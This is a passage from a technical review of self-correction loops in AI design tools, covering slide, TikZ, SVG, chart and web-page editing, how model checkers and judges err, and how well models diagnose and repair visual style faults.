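Across all 94 tasks that Jang and colleagues could score automatically, ACE averaged 4.23 for following instructions, compared with 3.81 for the rival system. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), and the gap was nearly the same with Gemini as the judge, at 4.62 to 4.21. The visual quality scores, 3.66 for ACE and 3.57 for the rival, were too close to separate the two systems.

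Such a lead can depend on a few tasks. On the 53-task subset, ACE scored 4.45 and the rival 4.09, but the rival produced no usable edit on three tasks. If those three scored close to zero, the rival averaged about 4.3 on the other 50, and most of the gap came from those failures. A user would care about them, but they are little evidence of the quality of the edits the rival did make.

ACE scored 4.04 in a single pass, so it had no lead on these tasks without correction. With correction, ACE took 116 seconds per task, while the rival took 203. ACE also cost less, at $0.55 per task compared with $0.97.

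PPTPilot averaged only 2.38 on the same 53 tasks, but it edited just 33 of the decks and averaged 3.73 on those.

### When the judge that guides the edits also scores them

GPT-5.5 both provided the critiques that guided ACE's edits and scored the results, which makes the evaluation circular. If the judge wrongly classified every footer as a leftover, its critiques would lead the editor to delete footers and the scores would rise, even if the user wanted to keep the page numbers. The scores would also rise if the judge were right about footers, so the increase can't show whether its classification was correct.

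Jang and colleagues respond with two kinds of evidence. First, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same decks before and after correction. Neither model had acted as the judge inside the loop.

| Judge | Average gain on 18 revised decks | Improved / same / worse | Average change on 35 identical decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 13 / 2 / 3 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 9 / 7 / 2 | 0.03 |
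| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.56 | 9 / 6 / 3 | 0.17 |

The gain was roughly two-thirds as large under the two other judges as under GPT-5.5. Jang and colleagues conclude that at most about a third of the measured gain comes from the editor fitting its edits to its own judge.

That is a little generous, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the edits and Gemini is the only one of the three judges that had no part in producing the decks. If each judge's scores drifted upward on the revised decks by as much as on the identical ones (last column), the real gains would be 0.80 for GPT-5.5, 0.58 for Claude and 0.39 for Gemini, about half of GPT-5.5's. With only 18 decks, none of these figures is precise, and all three models could share a mistaken preference.

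The other evidence comes from 26 human raters, who compared the corrected and uncorrected versions of 17 decks without knowing which was which. They preferred the corrected version in 48% of judgments and the uncorrected one in 11%, and called the remaining 41% a tie. The headline figure of 81% for the corrected version leaves out the ties. The raters were lab members and industry colleagues with no design expertise, and they agreed with one another only modestly. But they did not see the judge's scores, and a margin of more than four to one is hard to explain if the corrections only raised GPT-5.5's scores.

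The raters also compared ACE with the Claude Code system on 51 tasks and preferred ACE in 59% of decided judgments, a much narrower margin. Across both sets of comparisons, GPT-5.5's choice of which edit better followed the instruction matched the majority of raters in 80% of cases, excluding ties.

### Keeping the score separate from the loop

A cleaner test measures the result with something that never guided the corrections. *Any2Poster* (Vinaykumar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for posters made from papers, web pages and other documents. A vision-language model checks each panel of the poster for faults such as overflowing text, and the system edits the panel's code in a repair loop. The main score comes from a quiz in which other models see only the finished poster and answer multiple-choice questions about the original document. They answered 72.58% correctly with the repair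 loop and 55.50% without it.

A gain of 17 points is large, and it cannot come from posters being tailored to the model that inspected the panels. But it shows only that the posters were easier to get information from. A crowded, ugly poster could score well on the same quiz. On a different benchmark, which also scores layout and readability, Any2Poster received only 49.09 out of 100.

That benchmark comes from *AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses one evaluator to improve its poster system and a separate, fixed one to score the finished system. The system repeatedly rewrites its own prompts, tools and checks, and keeps a change only if the first evaluator's scores hold up on a second set of tasks. On ten papers, adding the finished system to seven combinations of model and coding agent raised the average score from 54.99 to 67.39.

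The separation is only partial, because both evaluators score posters on the same seven qualities, such as layout, readability and faithfulness to the source, and the same mistaken standard for layout could be built into both. A blind comparison by 11 reviewers provides a better check. When two posters were within three points of each other on the benchmark, the reviewers agreed with its preference only 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. When the gap was 20 points or more, agreement rose to 74.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest treating a large gap as more informative than a small one, which is sensible advice for automatic design scores in general. Small gains are also the most vulnerable to known faults in model judges, such as a bias towards whichever option comes first.

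### Going back to an earlier version

Three of the 18 decks that ACE revised ended with lower scores than they started with. The obvious remedy is rollback, in which the system saves every version and returns the earlier, higher-scoring one if the judge's score falls. Jang and colleagues calculated that this would raise ACE's average instruction score from 4.45 to 4.49 and its visual score from 4.02 to 4.06, and would remove every decline the judge had recorded.

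The judge that chooses the version can still be wrong. Gemini also rated three of the 18 decks as worse than before, and Claude rated two as worse. Jang and colleagues do not report whether rollback would have restored those decks.

Rollback can even make a system appear to improve a slide when it hasn't. Suppose the system makes three equally good versions, and the judge scores each one either half a point too high or half a point too low, at random. The first version's score will be right on average. But seven times out of eight, at least one of the three gets the higher score, so the best score will be 0.375 points too high on average, and the system would report an improvement of that size.

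*GameUIAgent* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) designs parts of game interfaces, such as collectible character cards, from written descriptions. GPT-4o scores a picture of the design from 1 to 10 for layout, consistency, readability, completeness and appearance. DeepSeek V3, the generator, then revises the two weakest aspects. The system stops when the average score reaches 7.5 or after two revisions. It returns the highest-scoring version, rolling back if necessary, so the final design never scores lower than the first.

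On 28 character cards, GPT-4o's average score rose from 5.93 to 6.89. Twenty-one cards scored higher, seven scored the same and none scored lower. Zeng and colleagues describe this as guaranteed "non-regressive quality". The guarantee holds for GPT-4o's scores because the original design is always one of the candidates, so the highest score can never be lower than the original's. But it would hold even if GPT-4o chose its scores at random, so it doesn't show whether the cards looked better.

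The scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o was only moderately consistent when it scored the same designs three times, with an agreement measure of 0.555 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored 20 of the designs, agreement among the three models was 0.021, or almost none. The designs' similar quality may partly explain this, since the measure falls when there is little difference to detect.

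Zeng and colleagues argue that the judge only needs to be consistent with itself, because the loop only compares versions of the same design. Such consistency is enough to show that the loop can raise GPT-4o's score, but not that it improves the design. They did no human evaluation and acknowledge that they have not established a link between the scores and designers' judgement.

The way the software drew the designs for the judge also changed the outcome. With flat colours, correction brought no average gain, and 76% of first revisions scored lower than the original. With gradients and shadows, which made overlapping elements easier to see, the average gain was 0.96 and only 7.7% of first revisions scored lower. A judge that cannot detect a fault gives the reviser little useful direction, even if the system keeps the best version.

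### Rollback with a score from fixed rules

EditPPT, from August 2026, combines rollback with a score that mostly doesn't depend on a model. Kim and colleagues wrote 183 editing tasks for 28 real presentations. For each task, they marked which shapes had to change, which could change and which had to stay the same. If a user asks for a new font in all the body text, for example, the footnotes may change font or keep the old one, but may not change colour. These marks allow different valid edits and remove the need for a finished deck to compare against. A program can score 157 of the tasks entirely by rule, and a model helps with the other 26, such as translations.

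The editor works on ordinary PowerPoint files. A planning agent finds the slides and shapes to change, and five specialist agents edit them with a fixed set of 37 tools. After each attempt, a program lists what changed, and a model checks the list against the request.

The system's next step depends on the kind of fault. If the edits so far are right but some are missing, the system keeps them and adds the rest. If it has changed something wrongly, it restores the earlier slide and tries again using the critique. After three failed attempts, it keeps the one with the fewest omissions if the checker found no wrong edits in it, and otherwise restores the original. Separating the two kinds of fault is more useful than giving a single score, because an incomplete edit and a damaging one need different treatment.

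With GPT-6 Luna, the full system completed 73.8% of the tasks, meaning it made every requested change correctly and changed nothing else. Without the checking loop, it completed 70.5%. The loop triggered a retry on 57 tasks and raised the number of these that succeeded from 16 to 22, which could be partly chance. There is stronger evidence that the loop prevented unwanted changes. On those 57 tasks, the share of correctly targeted slides with no unwanted changes rose from 93.0% to 97.7%. The loop also raised the cost per task by about 70%.

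The loop again mattered less than how the system made its edits. When Kim and colleagues replaced the specialists with one agent that could use every tool, but kept the checking loop, completion fell by 12 points to 61.7%. The single agent changed 98 slides that it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the full system. The checker did not catch those edits, most of which came from conditional requests across a whole deck, such as changing only the slides that mention a certain term.

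Fixed rules also cannot tell whether text has overflowed its box, because they compare properties such as font and position. Kim and colleagues looked for such faults separately in 3,149 edited slides and found new ones in 116 (3.7%). Two people reviewed 88 of the 116, and at least one confirmed a fault in 72. EditPPT can check for these faults with a vision-language model, but Kim and colleagues left that check off in all their main tests because it requires an image and another model call for every slide.

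## Correcting drawings made from code when the checker is often wrong

A program can list what changed on a slide because each shape has an identifier, but shapes in a TikZ drawing often have none. TikZ is a language for producing graphics in LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use for their papers. Its code is a series of commands that draw and fill shapes at given coordinates, and it may have no labels to distinguish a tooth from a fin. If a user asks a language model to remove a cartoon shark's teeth, the model may remove the fins instead. The edited code still runs and produces a tidy picture.

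In *LLM Code Customization with Visual Results*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2025) collected 100 editing requests for 45 TikZ drawings. Half concern animals and half scientific diagrams. Sixty-two change an existing feature, 25 add one and 13 remove one. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed only 27 of the edits, even counting the best of five attempts. The code rarely failed to run. Among 225 faulty edits from several models, the model failed to find the right feature in 67, found it but edited it wrongly in 65, and edited only part of it in 41. In another 19 it made the right change but also altered something else.

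No exact test can confirm that an edit removed a shark's teeth and changed nothing else, so a correction agent has to rely on a model's judgment. Reux and colleagues tested two models as checkers on the 100 correct pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision, given only the edited picture, wrongly rejected 51. GPT-4o-mini, given the pictures before and after the edit, wrongly rejected 28. On 232 faulty pictures, a Llama vision model wrongly accepted 48 (21%) and GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 20 (9%).

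### Testing correction with an unreliable checker

A 2026 study tested whether correction can still work when the checker is unreliable, using a revised version of these 100 edits. One of its two generators, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, got 20 to 24 of the edits right at the first attempt, while the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got about 75.

The same two models served as checkers. A checker could see the code, the picture or both, and it returned a score and a written critique. The study also included more elaborate checkers and two simple ones as controls, which made 20 pairings of generator and checker in total. Each pairing attempted every edit three times, with up to five rounds of revision per attempt.

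This produced 15,345 drawings, many of them duplicates. Eight people rated them, and an edit counted as correct only if it got the top rating, "Perfectly applied". The raters agreed closely (0.898, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings are a fairly solid standard for judging the checkers.

### How often the checkers were wrong

The study describes each checker by its precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of accepted drawings that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct drawings that the checker accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

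| Generator | Checker | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Code | 0.683 | 0.967 | 0.801 |
| Gemini | Gemini | Code and picture | 0.712 | 0.952 | 0.815 |
| Gemini | Gemini | Picture | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| Qwen | Gemini | Code | 0.533 | 0.937 | 0.680 |
| Qwen | Gemini | Code and picture | 0.691 | 0.857 | 0.765 |
| Qwen | Gemini | Picture | 0.674 | 0.919 | 0.778 |
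| Qwen | Qwen | Code | 0.302 | 0.950 | 0.458 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Code and picture | 0.277 | 0.897 | 0.423 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Picture | 0.316 | 0.783 | 0.450 |

The best checker was Gemini judging its own drawings using both the code and the picture. It accepted about 95% of the correct drawings, but 29% of the drawings it accepted were faulty. When Qwen judged its own drawings, around 70% of the ones it accepted were faulty.

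These figures slightly overstate the checkers' performance, because the study used the human ratings to choose the pass mark that gave each checker its highest F1. The best pass mark was usually a perfect score or very close to it, because the models gave high scores so freely that anything lower was a warning sign.

The best checker, with an F1 of 0.815, was only moderately better than having no checker at all. One of the elaborate checkers did best on Gemini's drawings with a pass mark of zero, which means accepting everything. Its F1 was then 0.751, and its precision was 0.601 because 60% of those drawings were correct. The comparison is approximate because the mix of drawings varied between pairings.

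If 600 of 1,000 drawings are correct, the best checker accepts roughly 58% of the faulty ones. With a recall of 0.952, it accepts 571 of the correct drawings. Its precision is 0.712, so those 571 make up 71.2% of the drawings it accepts, or 802 in total. The other 231 come from the 400 faulty drawings.

False acceptance is especially harmful in a loop because it ends the process. If the checker accepts the shark without fins in the first round, the system delivers it with no further revision. A false rejection leads to another round, which may spoil a correct drawing, but later rounds can still fix it. If the checker accepts nearly everything, even a good reviser gets few chances to correct errors.

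By contrast, the early checkers that Reux and colleagues tried rejected many correct pictures and accepted few faulty ones. The difference may arise because faulty drawings from stronger generators contain subtler mistakes. Gemini's scores matched the order of the human ratings fairly well for Qwen's drawings (0.765, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) but less well for its own (0.448). The study concludes that drawings from stronger generators are harder to judge. But Gemini's lower result came from judging its own work, and Qwen never checked Gemini's drawings, so some of the gap could come from a model missing its own mistakes.

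### More elaborate checkers

Breaking the judgement into smaller steps seems a natural way to reduce the checker's errors. One checker turned each request into a list of visual properties and checked each property separately. Another, called Agentic Vision, wrote code to examine the picture. A third used a segmentation tool, which outlines the separate objects in an image.

None of these checkers beat the simple ones. Agentic Vision matched the best result on Gemini's drawings, with an F1 of 0.814, but reached only 0.669 on Qwen's, compared with 0.778 for Gemini looking at the picture. The list of properties scored 0.775 on Gemini's drawings and 0.578 on Qwen's. The segmentation checker's scores on Gemini's drawings had almost no relation to the human ratings (0.003), so its best policy was to accept every drawing.

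Zhang and colleagues had much better results with small checking programs for room layouts, but those programs could calculate distances and overlaps from known coordinates and labelled furniture. A TikZ drawing has coordinates but no reliable labels, so a segmentation tool must first find the relevant parts of the picture, such as a shark's teeth, and any mistake there affects every later step.

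### Two control checkers

The first control was a checker that always returned the same message without looking at the drawing: "The customization is not applied, please apply it." This gave the generator no information about the drawing, so any improvement must have come from trying again.

Simply trying again helped Qwen quite a lot, bringing it to 28 to 30 correct edits, about as many as when it checked its own work. With Gemini's more informative critiques, it reached 33 to 36. Further attempts alone could therefore account for roughly half of the improvement that seems to come from Gemini's critiques. Madaan and colleagues made a similar comparison on computer code and found that the share was about a quarter.

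The same message made Gemini's results worse because of the break-even problem described in the first section. About three-quarters of Gemini's first drafts were already correct, so the message was usually false and prompted Gemini to change a good drawing. For Qwen, the message was usually true, and there were few correct drawings to spoil.

The second control gave only a score, without advice. It used CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are, to compare each new drawing with pictures that people had rated as perfect for the same edit. With this checker, Gemini went from about 75 correct edits to 85 by the fourth round. The best ordinary checker added only 2 correct edits according to the study's detailed results, or 5 according to its abstract.

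The similarity score helped because it stopped the loop when a drawing was right and let it continue when a drawing was wrong. It helped Qwen much less, because Qwen usually needed a description of what was wrong, which the score did not provide.

Nobody could use this second control in normal work, because it needs correct pictures of the finished edit, and a user who had one would not need to ask for the edit. The study could run it only after people had rated the other drawings. Huang and colleagues criticised earlier research for using correct answers to decide when to stop, but this study used them to measure how much a better decision could help. For Gemini, the control helped at least twice as much as the best ordinary checker.

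### Accurate verdicts and useful critiques

A checker can be good at deciding whether to accept a drawing but poor at explaining how to fix it, or the reverse. For example, Gemini judged Qwen's drawings more accurately from the picture alone (F1 of 0.778) than from the code alone (0.680). Yet Qwen gained 16 or 17 correct edits when Gemini could read the code, with or without the picture, and only 11 when Gemini saw just the picture.

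A likely reason is that a checker reading the code can identify the command that needs changing. A checker working from the picture can report that the fins are missing, but the reviser must still work out which lines previously drew them. The study did not test this explanation directly.

To see how critiques fail, the researchers examined 138 revisions, each consisting of a drawing, the critique it received and the next version. Some critiques were wrong because the checker described something that was not in the picture, invented part of the request or misunderstood what the user wanted.

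Other critiques were true but unhelpful. They had four main weaknesses, illustrated below with hypothetical comments on a drawing of a shark that has lost its fins but still has its teeth.

| Weakness | Hypothetical critique |
|---|---|
| Vague | The shark does not look right. |
| No guidance | The teeth are still visible. |
| Incomplete | Delete the white triangles in the mouth. |
| Forgets the request | The body looks bare without its fins, so put them back. |

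The third comment would lead to a shark with neither teeth nor fins, and the fourth would restore the original drawing. A useful critique would be to put back the deleted fins and remove the white triangles in the mouth. In the sample, revisions reached a perfect result only when the critique was precise, gave guidance, covered every fault and kept to the original request.

Even when a critique was sound, the generator sometimes ignored it or kept its existing solution. At other times it changed the code without meaningfully changing the drawing, for example by reformatting lines, adding comments or shifting the whole picture. Most revisions in the sample left the quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen could not carry out the advice.

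The researchers kept adding examples until they saw no new patterns. That is a reasonable way to identify the kinds of failure, but 138 cases from a few pairings are not a good basis for estimating how common each kind is.

They advise using the checker differently depending on the generator. A weak generator needs a critic that explains what to do, while a strong one needs a strict judge that stops the loop at the right time. Measuring these two abilities separately would also make sense, since a single score for the finished loop cannot show which one is at fault.

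### Training one model to draw and criticise

Qwen was a poor judge of its own TikZ drawings, but nobody had trained it to judge them. In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to draw, criticise and revise coloured icons in SVG, a common format for graphics that stay sharp at any size. The model works from a short description, such as a red lamp base with a yellow shade, so more than one result can be right.

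Training started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, and about 200,000 icons with descriptions. An early version of the model drew 50,000 drafts, many of them flawed. GPT-4o compared each draft with the original icon and wrote a score, a critique and suggestions. From these, the model learned to criticise a picture without seeing the original, and to turn a flawed draft and its critique into the original icon. In a second stage, it learned to prefer whichever of two drafts GPT-4o scored higher.

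In use, the model draws an icon and scores the render out of 10. If the score is below 9.5, it revises the code using its own critique, up to three times.

The main measure is Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. The table also gives an automatic aesthetic score, for which higher is better.

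| Version | FID | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.10 | 4.32 |
| Trained to draw, criticise and revise | 30.15 | 4.81 |
| With preference training | 29.76 | 4.84 |
| Best of four separate drafts | 28.43 | 4.85 |
| Up to three revisions | 26.18 | 4.89 |

Training accounts for 41 of the 45 points by which FID fell, and revision for less than 4. Producing four separate drafts took almost as long as revision (39 seconds against 42, compared with 9 for a single draft), and choosing the best of them gave more than a third of the improvement that revision did. Because the times were so similar, the rest of revision's improvement is better evidence than the total that the critiques themselves helped.

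FID doesn't measure the quality of individual icons, and it can improve because the pictures look more like the reference collection. The test icons came from the same three collections as the training icons, although Wang and colleagues kept the two sets separate. Revision raised the score for how well each picture matches its description only from 0.248 to 0.253. GPT-5 scored 0.278 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.285, both without a revision loop.

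The human evaluation is more convincing because the judges took no part in the loop. Five professional designers judged icons for 100 descriptions without knowing which model had made them. In 92% of cases, they judged the version after three revisions better than the first draft.

The critic's scores also correlated with the designers' ratings at 0.94. Correlation does not measure false acceptance, so this figure does not show that the critic passes fewer poor drawings than the TikZ checkers do. A critic that gave every icon two points too many could still have a perfect correlation while passing many poor icons. The correlation supports using the critic to rank drawings, but it is little evidence that 9.5 is the right score to stop at.

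Wang and colleagues also tried the loop on large models that they had not trained. Grok-4 improved most, with its FID falling from 41.39 to 32.85 over three revisions. In the paper's main comparison, however, Grok-4 scored 33.07 with a single attempt. Measured from the single-attempt scores in that comparison, Grok-4 improved by 0.22 points instead of 8.54, and GPT-5 by 1.4 instead of 3.2.

An alternative is to use a separate checker. *GVR-Coder* (2026) describes an SVG system in which Gemini 3 Pro checks the drawing and a reviser trained on about 20,000 repairs changes the code. The checker did not make the drawing, but the system is less convenient to run than a single small model.

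*ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) applies the single-model approach to educational animations written with Manim, a Python library. Its model is even smaller, with 4 billion parameters, and its results show the effects of the loop and of training separately. An outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the videos from 1 to 5.

| Version | Programs that produced a video | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
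| Untrained, single attempt | 7.0% | 2.34 |
| Untrained, with loop | 52.6% | 2.48 |
| Trained, single attempt | 64.4% | 2.82 |
| Trained, with loop | 88.6% | 2.89 |
| Extra training on its own mistakes, with loop | 96.6% | 2.94 |

The loop was very good at getting programs to run. For the trained model, it raised the share of programs that produced a video by 24 percentage points, but raised the average quality score by only 0.07. That average includes only programs that ran, so difficult programs fixed by the loop may have lowered it. Still, most of the measured benefit came where the loop had an exact error message.

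Small differences in the quality score are also hard to interpret. One person compared 98 pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them. Excluding ties, the person agreed with the judge on 79% of pairs when the judge's scores differed by at least half a point, but on only 29% when the scores differed by less than a quarter of a point.

A correct critique can still fail to produce a correct drawing. In one case, a list overlapped a progress bar, so the model moved the list down, which pushed part of it off the bottom of the screen. In the next revision, the model moved the list back up, and it overlapped the bar again. The system kept the first revision because its reviewer had scored it higher, so the list was still cut off in the finished video.

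### Other models and other kinds of drawing

The TikZ study covered only two generators and one language, and stopped after five rounds. Gemini ran with minimal thinking, so a checker with more time to reason might accept fewer faulty drawings. The study also required critiques to follow a set format, which may have ruled out more helpful ones. Its exact false acceptance rates are therefore unlikely to apply elsewhere, but results on other tasks support some of its broader findings.

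Charts are the closest case. In *VisEditBench* (Rahman, Azimlu and colleagues, 2026), models edited the code of charts, for example to stop labels overlapping or copy another chart's style. GPT-4o passed 55.8% of 1,395 tasks in a single attempt, and an agent built on GPT-4o passed 68.0%. The agent planned the edit, produced several versions, chose the best from their renders and revised it.

In an ablation, the pass rate fell to 59.9% without revision and to 61.9% without the choice between several versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the GPT-4o charts. Five people also assessed all 2,790 charts from the two main versions and confirmed the improvement.

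The largest gain was in copying a style, where the pass rate rose from 10% to 63% on 70 tasks. In these tasks, the checker can compare the draft with a picture of the desired style. The similarity control in the TikZ study also had something to compare drafts with, but here the comparison is legitimate because the user supplies the picture. Correction agents may therefore help designers who can supply a reference picture much more than those who can only describe what they want.

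With the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent raised the overall pass rate from 42% to 55%, but the pass rate fell from 28% to 2% on 116 tasks that asked for more robust charts.

Results for web pages are also mixed. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) reports that critiques based on screenshots improved pages from three models, but that performance sometimes got worse and further critiques brought diminishing returns.

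Results for three-dimensional objects are less encouraging. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for Blender, a 3D modelling package. When a program crashed, the model received the error message and could retry up to twice. Across 11 models, the retries raised the share of programs that ran without crashing from 69% to 97%.

Gao and colleagues then let models work freely as coding agents for 10 to 15 minutes, writing, running and editing their programs. Nearly all the programs ran, but among objects that both methods produced, the agents' versions were no closer to the intended shape than those from a single attempt. Disconnected and floating parts remained common, and these faults don't trigger an error message.

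## Whether models can judge and repair visual style

A checker has to compare the parts of a web page with one another to find incoherent style, such as one heading that is smaller than its neighbours or one card with square corners in a row of rounded ones. Finding generic style requires comparing the page with other pages.

Some rules for coherent pages are exact enough for a program to test. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, worked with three senior designers on a guideline for business software. It includes these rules:

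| Aspect | Rule | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Gaps measure 4, 12 or a multiple of 8 pixels | Gaps of 14, 15 and 7 pixels |
| Type | An application has at most five type sizes | A sixth size for a single caption |
| Colour | About 60% main colour, 30% secondary and 10% accent | An accent colour over half the page |
| Consistency | Equivalent cards share the same corners, shadows and spacing | One square-cornered card among rounded ones |

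A program can measure a departure from these rules but can't determine whether it is a mistake. For example, a page covered in one accent colour breaks the colour rule, but the client may have wanted it that way.

### The recognisable look of AI-made pages

Much of the evidence for a generic AI look comes from people who noticed it while browsing. West's *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* lists purple gradients, the typeface Inter, rounded cards with soft shadows, and three feature boxes with icons. West traces the purple to Tailwind CSS, a popular library of page styles. In August 2025 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, half-apologised for making every button in its ready-made components indigo. That colour would have been very common in the web code that models learned from. This explanation for the purple is plausible, but a matching colour doesn't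 prove it.

The look has changed since then. CodePen's *chris corner check it b4 u wreck it* (2026) describes a restaurant website that the writer immediately recognised as Claude Code's work. The writer found such pages much nicer than earlier ones, but "same-y" and full of simple mistakes. *WebViSE* (2026), a website generation project from October, instructs models to avoid dark neon colours unless the request supports them, and not to use beige, cream or off-white as a "safe" replacement. This suggests that banning one default tends to produce another.

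More specific instructions can help. In *Generative UI* (2026), replacing a short style note with a detailed one that named colours and fonts gave the pages, including their images and icons, a consistent look. People who request a page without mentioning style get the default style. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues argue that effortless generation makes this worse. They recommend "productive friction", meaning steps that encourage people to challenge what the tool gives them.

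*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the similarity by giving 24 design tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel v0, and comparing screenshots of the 120 resulting pages. Claude and Vercel v0 made the most similar pages in overall appearance and colour. The paper concludes that the tools converge in appearance and layout, because the average distances between pairs of tools fell in a narrow range (0.119 to 0.151 for appearance). But a narrow range only shows that all the pairs differed by about the same amount. To show that the pages were unusually alike, the study would need a comparison, such as pages by five human designers.

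Websites were growing more alike before generative AI. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (Goree et al., 2021) found that differences in layout shrank by more than 30% after 2007, largely because developers adopted shared libraries.

### How well models match designers' scores

Deng and colleagues collected 1,395 working web pages from real sites, public datasets and AI models. Three designers from a group of 51 professionals rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, typography, layout and consistency. Seven designers gave every page they rated the same extreme score, so the researchers removed those designers' ratings and averaged the rest.

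Seven frontier models then scored the same pages. Their scores' rank correlation with the designers' scores was 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 means the same order. The models' scores differed from the designers' by 0.81 to 1.25 points on average.

Part of the gap arises because the designers agreed with one another only modestly (0.368 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.637, so even a judge that perfectly captured the designers' shared opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.80, the square root of 0.637. The best models are still well below 0.80.

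An overall score is much less useful for finding particular faults. When Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged pages, the overall score stayed the same in 83.5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% for Qwen3.8-Max. A correction agent that relied on these scores would usually fail to distinguish the damaged page from the original. It is unclear how far the scores should have fallen, because designers rated only the undamaged pages and many of the faults were mild.

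### One damaged page

To test diagnosis and repair, Deng and colleagues wrote 13 rules for damaging a page. Five concern type, such as changing the size or weight of one of several headings at the same level, adding another typeface, or misaligning the text in a table. Three alter the layout, two the spacing, two the colours and one the corners of a card. Software applied the rules to 660 pages and introduced 1,209 faults. Type accounts for 59% of the faults and colour for only 3%, so the results provide little evidence about how well models judge colour.

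Suppose a shop's page has a row of five product cards, each with a 20-pixel heading and rounded corners. The software shrinks one heading to 16 pixels and makes another card's corners nearly square. The page still works, and every word is readable.

For the diagnosis, the model receives pictures of the undamaged page and the damaged one in random order. It has to pick the damaged one, name the kinds of fault (typography and visual style), and draw a box around each affected area. A box counts only if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. If the correct box around the heading is 24 pixels tall, a box of the same size drawn 10 pixels too low fails, because the two boxes share only 14 of the 34 pixels of height they cover together, or 41%.

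The same model then receives the damaged picture, the page's code and its own diagnosis, and writes a change to the code to repair the page. Here it should restore the heading to 20 pixels and make the corners match the other cards. A program checks that both faults are gone, the content is intact, nothing else has got much worse, and the visible changes stay within the permitted area. Enlarging all five headings to 24 pixels would make them consistent but could fail the last check. A model that diagnosed only the heading fault can still pass if its change also happens to fix the corners.

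The diagnosis is easier than the one a design tool faces, because a tool has no sound copy of the page for comparison.

### Diagnosis and repair results

The table shows the seven frontier models. Guessing would pick the damaged page 50% of the time. The last column measures how closely correct diagnosis and successful repair go together.

| Model | Damaged page picked | Diagnosis fully correct | Repair successful | Association |
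|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 0.30 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% | 0.07 |

Models could usually tell which page was damaged but rarely gave a complete account of the damage. Much of the difficulty was in drawing boxes to mark where the faults were. Grok 4.6 and Kimi-K3 were about equally good at naming the kinds of fault, scoring 42.7 and 43.3 out of 100, but Grok scored only 6.5 for location, against 26.7 for Kimi.

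The models successfully repaired pages far more often than they fully diagnosed them. Opus 5 repaired at least 51% of the pages without a full diagnosis, and Grok repaired at least 67% that way.

The page's code helps explain this. If four headings are one size and the fifth is another, a model can find the odd one out in the code without looking at the picture. When Deng and colleagues withheld the picture, Kimi-K3's repair rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 34.2% to 33.2%. Qwen3.8-Max depended on the picture much more, falling from 54.7% to 25.3%. Repairing from code is acceptable for a design tool, but it works best when the right answer is to match the neighbouring elements, and it helps little with a page whose elements are all equally dull.

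Pages with several faults were harder to repair completely. Opus 5 fully repaired 85.9% of pages with one fault, 68.0% of those with two or three, and 51.7% of those with four to six. This is roughly what we would expect if it fixed each fault independently, since an 85.9% chance per fault gives a 74% chance of fixing two and 63% of fixing three. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell more steeply, from 85.0% with one fault to 46.6% with two or three, possibly because it stopped looking after finding the first fault.

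### Whether a correct diagnosis helps the repair

The association in the table is 0 if diagnosis and repair succeed independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For this measure, a diagnosis counts as correct if the model picks the damaged page and names exactly the right kinds of fault, regardless of the boxes.

To see what 0.32 means for Opus 5, suppose it diagnosed half the pages correctly by this standard. Given its overall repair rate of 75.6%, it would repair about 89% of the pages it diagnosed correctly and still repair about 62% of the others.

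Pages that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair, so the association between correct diagnosis and successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis helped. Deng and colleagues tested this by running repairs with and without the model's diagnosis. On pages with a correct diagnosis, including it raised the repair rate by 8.7 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 17.2 for Kimi-K3 and 24.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. On pages with an incorrect diagnosis, including it lowered Kimi-K3's rate by 17.5 points. A correction agent might therefore do better to withhold doubtful critiques from the reviser.

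### Locating faults in graphic designs

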